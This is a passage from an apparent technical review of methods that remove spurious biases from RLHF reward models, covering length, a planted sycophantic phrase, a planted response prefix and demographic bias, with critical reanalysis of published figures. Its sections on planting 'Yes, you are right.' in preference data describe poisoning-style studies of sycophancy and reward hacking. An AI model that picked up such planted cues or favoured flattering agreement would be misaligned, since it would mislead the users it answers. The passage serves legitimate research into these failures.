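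The choice between a marginal and a label-conditional penalty matters because they can err in opposite directions. If labellers judge well and longer answers tend to be better, a heavy marginal penalty can lower the reward for every long response, and the policy would then prefer a short answer to an equally good long one. If labellers like length for its own sake, label-conditional matching tends to leave part of their bias in place.

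A level line may also be the wrong target. If the longer samples were often better, a reward model that judged only quality would rank them higher, and a level line would mean the correction had gone too far. Fein and colleagues therefore held correctness fixed in their test, which several newer reward models failed by penalizing verbose answers.

Shinoda and colleagues show how overcorrection can go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure. They applied two length corrections to existing reward models, the penalty of 0.001 per character and the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. They then tested the models on RM-Bench, where the better response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" split and the plainer style in the "hard" split. Style here includes formatting as well as length.

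| Reward model and correction | Better response more elaborate | Better response plainer | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

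Calibration made GRM almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair, which means it had nearly no preference between elaborate and plain responses. The same method moved FsfairX from strongly favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones, without changing its overall accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of pair at several weights of the MMD penalty would show at what weight, if any, the penalty stops removing the bias toward elaborate responses and starts adding one toward plain responses.

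ODIN, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, illustrates the opposite failure. Its reward model has two outputs computed from the same internal features, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The preference loss applies to their sum. An added term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and raises the length score's correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length}).$$

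Chen and colleagues compute the correlation over the whole batch by gathering the scores from all GPUs. Another term keeps the two outputs' weight vectors orthogonal, and PPO then uses only the quality score.

ODIN nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, its own measure of the correction, but it still preferred longer responses more often than annotators did. On test pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.2%. ODIN's accuracy was 82.4% when the chosen response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. Since the chosen response was longer in 66% of the pairs, ODIN must have preferred the longer response in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators.

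ODIN still favoured the longer response more often than the annotators did, even though its scores had a near-zero correlation with length across prompts. The MMD penalty also pools scores across prompts, so it could leave a similar preference in place.

Chen and colleagues had eight students compare responses from policies matched for average length. The students preferred responses from the policies trained with ODIN to responses from those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Wang and colleagues report no human comparison. Chen and colleagues also found that a tuned length penalty on its own improved the Pareto front, but less than ODIN did.

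### The planted phrase

Wang and colleagues tested for a fixed phrase that they planted in the data, which is narrower than the usual sense of sycophancy as agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They took questions from earlier work on sycophancy and had the user add, in effect, "I think the answer is this, but I'm really not sure." The chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the pairs, and the rejected response began with it in the other 20%. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the resulting 1,727 training examples together with general conversations, trained the reward models, and ran PPO for two epochs with $\beta$ initially at 0.01.

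For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the final policy and searched them for the planted phrase. By their measure, the phrase persisted in 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with marginal matching and 19.78% with label-conditional matching. This ranking agrees with the theory, which favours label-conditional matching because the phrase was planted in a way that depended on the label.

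The figures are averages over three PPO runs. They equal 253, 171 and 54 out of 273, which suggests a test set of 91 prompts. The differences are too large to be sampling noise even with so few prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated only PPO, so the averages don't show how much the results would change with a newly trained reward model. They chose the penalty weights from eight values between 0 and 10, but don't report which they chose or how. If they chose the weights using the same measure and prompts, the figures are somewhat optimistic.

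A bigger problem is that they describe the measure in two ways. In one sentence they check whether the phrase appears in *any* of the 50 responses to a prompt, but in the next, their table reports the percentage of prompts for which *all* 50 responses contain it. The table below shows how often a single response would contain the phrase under each description, assuming every response to every prompt is equally likely to contain it.

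| Reward model | Reported share of prompts | Share of responses, if "any" | Share of responses, if "all 50" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 5.1% | 99.8% |
| Marginal matching | 62.64% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| Label-conditional matching | 19.78% | 0.4% | 96.8% |

The chance probably varies between prompts, which would bring the two descriptions closer together. However much it varies, if the figure for label-conditional matching means "any", at most 19.78% of the policy's responses contained the phrase, and the true share could be close to zero. If it means "all 50", at least 19.78% did, and the true share could be well over 90%.

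Wang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model tends to produce the phrase by default, but they don't report how often it did so before PPO. It learned from chosen responses, 80% of which began with the phrase, so it may have written the phrase about 80% of the time. A reward model that scored responses the same with or without the phrase would not push the policy to change that rate. The rate is also sensitive to small differences in reward. By the formula for the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.01$, a bonus of 0.014 for the phrase would raise its share from 80% to 94%, and a deduction of the same size would lower it to 50%.

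Under the "any" description, label-conditional matching probably overcorrected. The phrase fell from 80% of responses to less than 20%, so the reward model must have given lower scores to the phrase or to something that went with it. Under the "all 50" description, the fine-tuned model would have scored close to zero, because a phrase that has an 80% chance of appearing in each response almost never appears in 50 in a row. A result of 19.78% could then mean that the reward model still scored the phrase slightly higher. The "all 50" description fits the ordinary reward model better, since a policy that starts at 80% and gets higher reward for using the phrase should end up using it nearly always.

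The test can show only a limited amount about sycophancy because the user always suggests the correct answer, which makes "Yes, you are right." true. A correct response agrees with the user even without the phrase, so the data cannot distinguish a reward model that rewards correctness from one that rewards agreement. Testing for agreement with false beliefs would require prompts in which the user is wrong. A penalty on the phrase would not change a general preference for agreement, and the policy could switch to "That's correct", which a search for the exact phrase would miss. There are also no figures on whether the policies' answers stayed accurate.

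Li and colleagues planted the same phrase in a different preference dataset, but measured the reward model instead of the policy, so the policy's default writing did not matter. They compared accuracy on unaltered pairs with accuracy after adding the phrase to every rejected response. In their most heavily altered training set, 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, and 70% of those had it on the chosen response. For an ordinary reward model trained on this set, accuracy fell from 86.4% on unaltered pairs to 79.7% with the phrase added. With their method, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

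This design can also detect overcorrection. When Li and colleagues put the phrase mostly on rejected responses in training, adding it to rejected test responses raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 82.3% to 90.7%, because the model had learned to penalize the phrase. The same test on a reward model with label-conditional matching would show whether it ignored "Yes, you are right." or penalized it. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the MMD penalty.

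### An outside comparison

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides an outside test of the MMD penalty. It compares the penalty and ODIN with the paper's own method, CausalRM.

CausalRM does not need a named spurious variable. It splits the reward model's internal features into two shorter vectors. One, with 128 dimensions, is supposed to hold whatever determines the true reward, and the score depends on it alone. The other, with 512 dimensions, is supposed to hold everything else, such as length or style. Four additions to the preference loss shape the split:

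- Two terms limit how much information each vector can carry.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original features from both vectors together, so that neither becomes empty.
- An adversary tries to predict the labellers' choices from the second vector, and the rest of the network trains to make it fail.

If length helps predict the choices, training with the adversary favors removing it from the second vector, even though spurious features belong there. Only the limit on information works against keeping length in the first vector. Yang and colleagues prove that training can recover the right split under certain conditions, but one of these is an invariance assumption that preference data cannot confirm. In practice, the adversary helped. Without it, the average score varied about four times as much with length.

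In the first of two tests, reward models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones, with length as the spurious variable. In the second, reward models were trained on conversations in which the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" had been added to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the prefix was added to 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones.

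The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the better response higher. "Familiar" pairs come from the same sources as the training data, and "new" pairs come from other benchmarks. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits the information in the features but doesn't separate them. Like CausalRM, it doesn't need a named variable.

| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new | Planted prefix, familiar | Planted prefix, new |
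| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

The MMD penalty improved on the ordinary reward model in every column and did slightly better than ODIN. The gains in mathematics were small, at 1.4 and 0.6 points. The ordinary model's average had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, so the smaller gain could be noise. Yang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the MMD penalty.

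The mathematics test is useful partly because the ordinary reward model was biased against longer solutions there, rather than toward them, so a method that only penalizes length would have made the bias worse. To measure the remaining bias, Yang and colleagues sorted the correct test solutions into bins by length, put the scores on a common scale, and computed the standard deviation of the bins' average scores. It was 0.09 with the MMD penalty, 0.12 with ODIN, 0.03 with CausalRM, and 0.14 with a version of CausalRM without the split, which is equivalent to InfoRM.

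This measure pools scores across prompts, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so part of the spread may reflect difficulty instead of length. Because it compares correct solutions of different lengths, the measure is also close to what label-conditional matching minimizes in training. If Yang and colleagues used label-conditional matching, a remaining spread three times that of CausalRM suggests that the penalty weight was low or that the match on the training data did not carry over to new solutions.

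The gains were much larger with the planted prefix. If the prefix was added independently to each training response, it appeared on only the chosen response in 64% of pairs and on only the rejected one in 4%, making it a far stronger clue than the 80:20 split of "Yes, you are right." Under the same assumption, exactly one response had the prefix in 42% of test pairs. A reward model that always followed the prefix in those pairs would get half of them right. If its accuracy on the remaining pairs was 70.6%, the score of an ordinary model trained and tested on unaltered familiar data, its overall accuracy would be 62%. The ordinary model trained on the planted data scored 59.2%, so it was largely following the prefix.

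The MMD penalty recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the ordinary model had lost, on both familiar and new pairs. InfoRM, which had no information about the prefix, scored only 0.3 and 0.6 points lower. Naming the spurious variable therefore helped little in this test, although the usual argument for the MMD penalty is that naming the variable should let a developer remove its influence more reliably. In mathematics, the penalty's advantage over InfoRM was larger on familiar pairs, at 3.2 points.

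Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, CausalRM, which came first in every column. They report how they chose CausalRM's settings and how sensitive it is to them, but they don't report the MMD penalty's weight, bandwidth, number of bins or form of matching. They presumably wrote their own version of the penalty, since Wang and colleagues have no public code. If that version used marginal matching, the prefix test would understate what the penalty can do, because the planting of the prefix again depended on the label. The results are stronger evidence that the penalty helps than that CausalRM outperforms it.

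Li and colleagues warn that the MMD penalty may distort the reward by making the scores of different kinds of response converge. They describe the penalty as matching the scores of chosen responses to those of rejected ones, which would destroy the preference signal, but both forms of the penalty compare responses with different values of $Z$ instead. The penalty could still distort the reward to a lesser degree when quality is associated with $Z$, though accuracy rose in both of Yang and colleagues' tests.

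These results concern reward models only. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the ordinary reward model, InfoRM, CausalRM and one other method, but not with the MMD penalty or ODIN. Their mathematics results show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how a policy trained on it will behave. InfoRM's accuracy on familiar pairs was less than two points below the ordinary reward model's, but the policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary model. The InfoRM policy had learned to write incomplete solutions that often left out the final answer in the required format.

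## Measured effects on demographic bias

In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues used the age, gender and race of the people mentioned in a conversation as the spurious variable. They report that policies trained with the MMD penalty discriminated less than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model in hypothetical decisions about loans, jobs and medical care. Their averages support this, but much of the improvement comes from age alone, and how the penalty works does not readily explain it.

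### Sorting conversations by keyword

The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies. Wang and colleagues kept the 35,567 samples that contained a word from a list of demographic terms. They used 90% of these for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. They then sorted the samples into the 60 bins, whose categories came from the same list.

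| Attribute | Categories, with some of their keywords |
| --- | --- |
| Age | childhood (kid, baby, teen); young adult (adult, young); middle age (middle-aged, mature, sophisticated); elderly (old, senior, aged) |
| Gender | male (man, masculine); female (woman, feminine); non-binary (non-binary, queer, gay, lesbian) |
| Race | white (white, european, middle eastern); Black (black, african); Asian (asian, chinese, indian); Latino (latino, hispanic); Indigenous (indigenous, native) |

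Many of the demographic keywords often have nothing to do with a person's group. The phrase "old laptop" would count as a reference to elderly people, "native speaker" to Indigenous people and "mature cheese" to middle-aged people. Demir and colleagues had to exempt phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" from their rules for swapping demographic words, but Wang and colleagues mention no exceptions. Wang and colleagues also count "gay" and "lesbian" as non-binary, although these words describe sexual orientation, so a conversation about a gay man has keywords for two genders.

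Each bin combines an age, a gender and a race, but few conversations mention exactly one of each. "A young woman" has no stated race, and a story about a Black teenager and an elderly white neighbour mentions two races and two ages. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they binned such texts. Their filter also accepted words for nationality and religion, such as "german" and "church", which belong to none of the 60 bins. The number of bins is also uncertain, because they write that each row of their keyword tables was a bin, which would make 12 bins rather than 60.

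*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a version of MinDiff that allows groups to overlap, so a text can belong to several. It compares each group's distribution with a weighted average over the groups. With the 12 keyword categories as groups, the penalty would need 12 comparisons instead of 1,770, and a text without a stated race could still count toward its age and gender groups.

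The groups also differ in what people were asking for. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that crowdworkers were asking for help in about 73% of the data and trying to provoke harmful replies in the rest. "Old" and "young" appear disproportionately in the help-seeking part. An age bin may therefore contain more cooking advice and fewer provocations than other bins, and its scores could differ for that reason alone.

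HH-RLHF contains a spurious association between identity terms and refusal that a penalty might remove. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on the full dataset with DPO. The trained model refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". When they removed every training sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals fell for almost all the terms.

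### Decisions about hypothetical people

Wang and colleagues used Discrim-Eval, a test from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), and did not measure refusals. The test has 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to approve a person's loan, grant them parole or offer them a job, and "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. In the explicit version, the prompt states the person's age, race and gender. Combining the 70 questions with nine ages, five races and three genders gives 9,450 prompts. The implicit version still states the age as a number but replaces race and gender with a name that suggests them, such as Jalen Washington.

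For each prompt, Tamkin and colleagues take the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" and compute the log-odds, $y = \log(p_{\text{yes}}/p_{\text{no}})$. They then fit a mixed-effects regression,

$$y = X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ measure the average effect of each attribute compared with a 60-year-old white man, and $u$ lets the effects vary from one decision to another. A coefficient of 0 means no difference on average. A coefficient of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, and a negative one would lower it. In tests, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. The most effective additions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, reduced the average score to about 0.15.

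Wang and colleagues report one number per attribute, always positive, although gender has two coefficients and race has four, and they don't explain how they combined the coefficients. If they averaged the signed values, a bias of +0.3 toward one group and −0.3 against another would come out as zero. Readers also can't tell which groups a policy favoured. Because the regression estimates age, gender and race separately, it would not detect a bias against a particular combination of them, and detecting such biases is the main reason to use 60 combined bins.

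### The reported scores

| | Fine-tuned only | Ordinary reward model | Label-conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit, gender | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Explicit, race | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Explicit, age | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Explicit, average | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implicit, gender | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Implicit, race | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
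| Implicit, age | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Implicit, average | 0.334 | 0.224 | 0.158 | 0.107 |
| Overall average | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

Marginal matching cut the overall average by about half, with nearly all of the reduction in the implicit questions. For a decision with a 50% chance of "yes", the implicit average of 0.224 corresponds to a difference of 5.6 percentage points, and 0.107 to 2.7 points. The explicit questions had little bias to remove, since their averages correspond to less than half a percentage point for every policy.

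Some scores got worse. Implicit gender bias rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under label-conditional matching, which is higher than before any reward training. Explicit age bias rose from 0.007 to 0.018 under both forms but remained tiny. The reported average of the three implicit scores for label-conditional matching contains a small arithmetic error. It should be 0.168, not 0.158, which would make the overall average for that form 0.089.

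Age accounts for almost two thirds of marginal matching's improvement on the implicit questions, and for all of label-conditional matching's. For gender and race, the two attributes that names actually imply, marginal matching lowers the implicit average from the ordinary reward model's 0.21 to 0.14, while label-conditional matching does not improve it (0.22).

The reduction in age bias could be large in practice. Tamkin and colleagues standardized age, so their coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, or about 26 years. If Wang and colleagues did the same, then at a score of 0.261, an 80-year age difference would change a 50% chance to 69% or 31%, depending on which age the policy favours. At a score of 0.036, the same difference would change it only to 53% or 47%.

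The policy trained with the ordinary reward model has an age score of 0.007 in one version of Discrim-Eval and 0.261 in the other, even though both versions state the age outright. A name in the prompt might change the effect of age somewhat, but a 37-fold difference suggests that the two versions differ in some other way, perhaps in how the answers were scored. Until someone explains the difference, an average of the two versions' scores doesn't mean much.

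Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the regression and don't report how much any of these figures vary between training runs. They plotted results for several penalty weights but didn't identify the weight behind the table. If they picked the best weight for each form using this same test, the scores are somewhat optimistic. Differences of 0.01 in the explicit half could easily be noise, and the larger ones are hard to judge without intervals.

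A policy could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer. Tamkin and colleagues raise this problem, and they checked that decisions under their best prompts still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. Wang and colleagues don't report a similar check. They compared general quality on 1,000 prompts from the HH-RLHF test set by having a judge (GPT-4 in the main text, GPT-4o in the appendix) choose between responses from the penalized policy and the ordinary one. They conclude that the penalty had minimal impact. With 1,000 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a loss of two or three points could go unnoticed. Their judge template puts the penalized policy's response first, and they don't mention repeating the comparisons in the opposite order.

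### A group that both answers share

In Discrim-Eval, the demographic group appears in the prompt, which the "yes" and "no" answers share. A reward model can therefore satisfy marginal matching by shifting the rewards of both answers by the same amount for a given prompt, which doesn't affect the policy. Marginal matching still reduced this kind of bias more than label-conditional matching did, although one would expect the opposite because label-conditional matching also constrains reward margins.

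The gains unexpectedly extended to the implicit questions, which distinguish people by personal names and numeric ages. The keyword list includes neither, so the bins contained no direct information about these features. A "20-year-old" might even have counted as elderly because of the word "old".

Perhaps the penalty worked through keywords in the responses. If only one of two replies mentions a woman, the replies can fall into different bins, and the penalty then affects how the reward model compares them. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues also sketch a "tentative approach" that fills one prompt template with different demographic groups. With such training data, the penalty could act on differences between groups for the same question, and the test would be much more similar to the training data. It is unclear whether they trained on such data, since their main text describes only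 the filtered conversations.

A third possibility is that the penalty shrank the rewards, leaving the policy closer to the fine-tuned model. The explicit scores fit this explanation, because both penalized policies are within 0.006 of the fine-tuned model on every attribute, but the implicit scores don't, because the fine-tuned model has the highest average bias. The experiment can't show which of these happened. Testing whether the reward model itself scores "yes" and "no" with a different gap for different groups would help.

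### Group bias in other reward models

Demir and colleagues made a related measurement on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, by scoring the same response under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. On average, the response scored 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.24 higher for a man than for a woman. These average differences are a prompt offset, so they don't affect the policy.

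However, the gap depended on which version of the prompt the response was written for. Responses that the policy wrote for the white version scored 0.33 higher under that version than under the Black version, while responses written for the Black version scored only 0.15 higher under the white one. Demir and colleagues treat half the difference, 0.09, as a bonus for responses tailored to the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus is 0.15. This bonus affects training because it rewards the policy for answering the two groups differently. A marginal penalty on these scores would mostly respond to the harmless average gap of 0.24.

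Demir and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward model widened the gap on Discrim-Eval, whereas Wang and colleagues' overall average fell from 0.171 to 0.121 with the ordinary reward model. The models' different starting points may explain why the results differ. Demir and colleagues had fine-tuned their model only on conversations that didn't refer to people, and it had little bias to begin with.

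Other biases concern groups that appear in the response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that some reward models give very low scores to words for minority groups, even as answers to a positive prompt, probably because such words are common in rejected training responses. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that reward models for image generators score pictures of white people higher, even when the prompt asks for someone "dishonest". A prompt offset can't remove these biases, since the competing responses have different values of $Z$. These biases would test the MMD penalty better than Discrim-Eval does.

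*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a response's dialect by using fixed rules to translate a reward-model benchmark from mainstream English into African American Language. Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models tested, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Every model also scored the mainstream versions higher, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. But rule-based translations can sound unnatural, and the results for text written by people were mixed. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and nine scored the African American Language version higher.

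*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also reported inconsistent dialect preferences in reward models. The models scored isolated words found only in the African American dialect higher than words found only in standard English, but penalized the dialect in complete reasoning problems by an amount that varied with the task and model. A fixed bonus for one dialect would therefore be a poor correction. The MMD penalty doesn't require specifying the direction of the bias, but if that direction reverses between tasks, pooling them could hide the bias.

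A large gap between groups' average scores can also mean little. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score 2,000 real paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, treating the fields as occupational groups. All eight models had significant differences between fields. But every abstract had its own prompt, so the differences could be prompt offsets with no effect on a policy. They also divided the largest gap by the average score, which gave 263% for one model, but that percentage depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point.

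### Comparing groups without the offset

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) avoids the offset by constraining comparisons instead of scores. Its method, FARO, constrains the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. The demographic parity version requires the average of this probability to be nearly the same in every group. Because the probability depends only on the margin, the model can't use offsets to satisfy the constraint. Unlike the MMD, the constraint compares only averages. Like label-conditional matching, it can leave the annotators' own biases in place.

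Choi and colleagues tested FARO on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Some are ambiguous and give too little information to answer, so a model may rely on stereotypes. For Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.73 to 6.81 with the demographic parity constraint, and to 12.96 with an equalized odds constraint. Accuracy on these questions stayed between 63% and 64%. For two other small models, the demographic parity constraint reduced bias by about a fifth. However, the study compared FARO with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without a constraint. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the preference training itself.

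Demir and colleagues tested what the offset does when the policy is trained to match average rewards between groups. Their simpler objective compares the average reward of responses to the female prompt with that of responses to the male prompt, each scored under its own prompt. The other first swaps the gendered words in one set of responses, so that the reward model can score both sets under the same prompt. If $x$ is the female prompt, $y$ a response to it, $y'$ a response to the male prompt and $\tau$ the swap, this second objective penalizes the square of

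$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))],$$

plus the same quantity with the prompts reversed. Any offset for the female prompt is in both terms and cancels.

Three language models judged how consistently the trained policies treated the groups. They considered each response's substance and tone, how capable it assumed the person was, and any unrequested remarks about race or gender. The objective with the swap scored highest. With the simpler objective, responses still differed in substance and in how they discussed identity. Every objective Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none kept it at its starting level.
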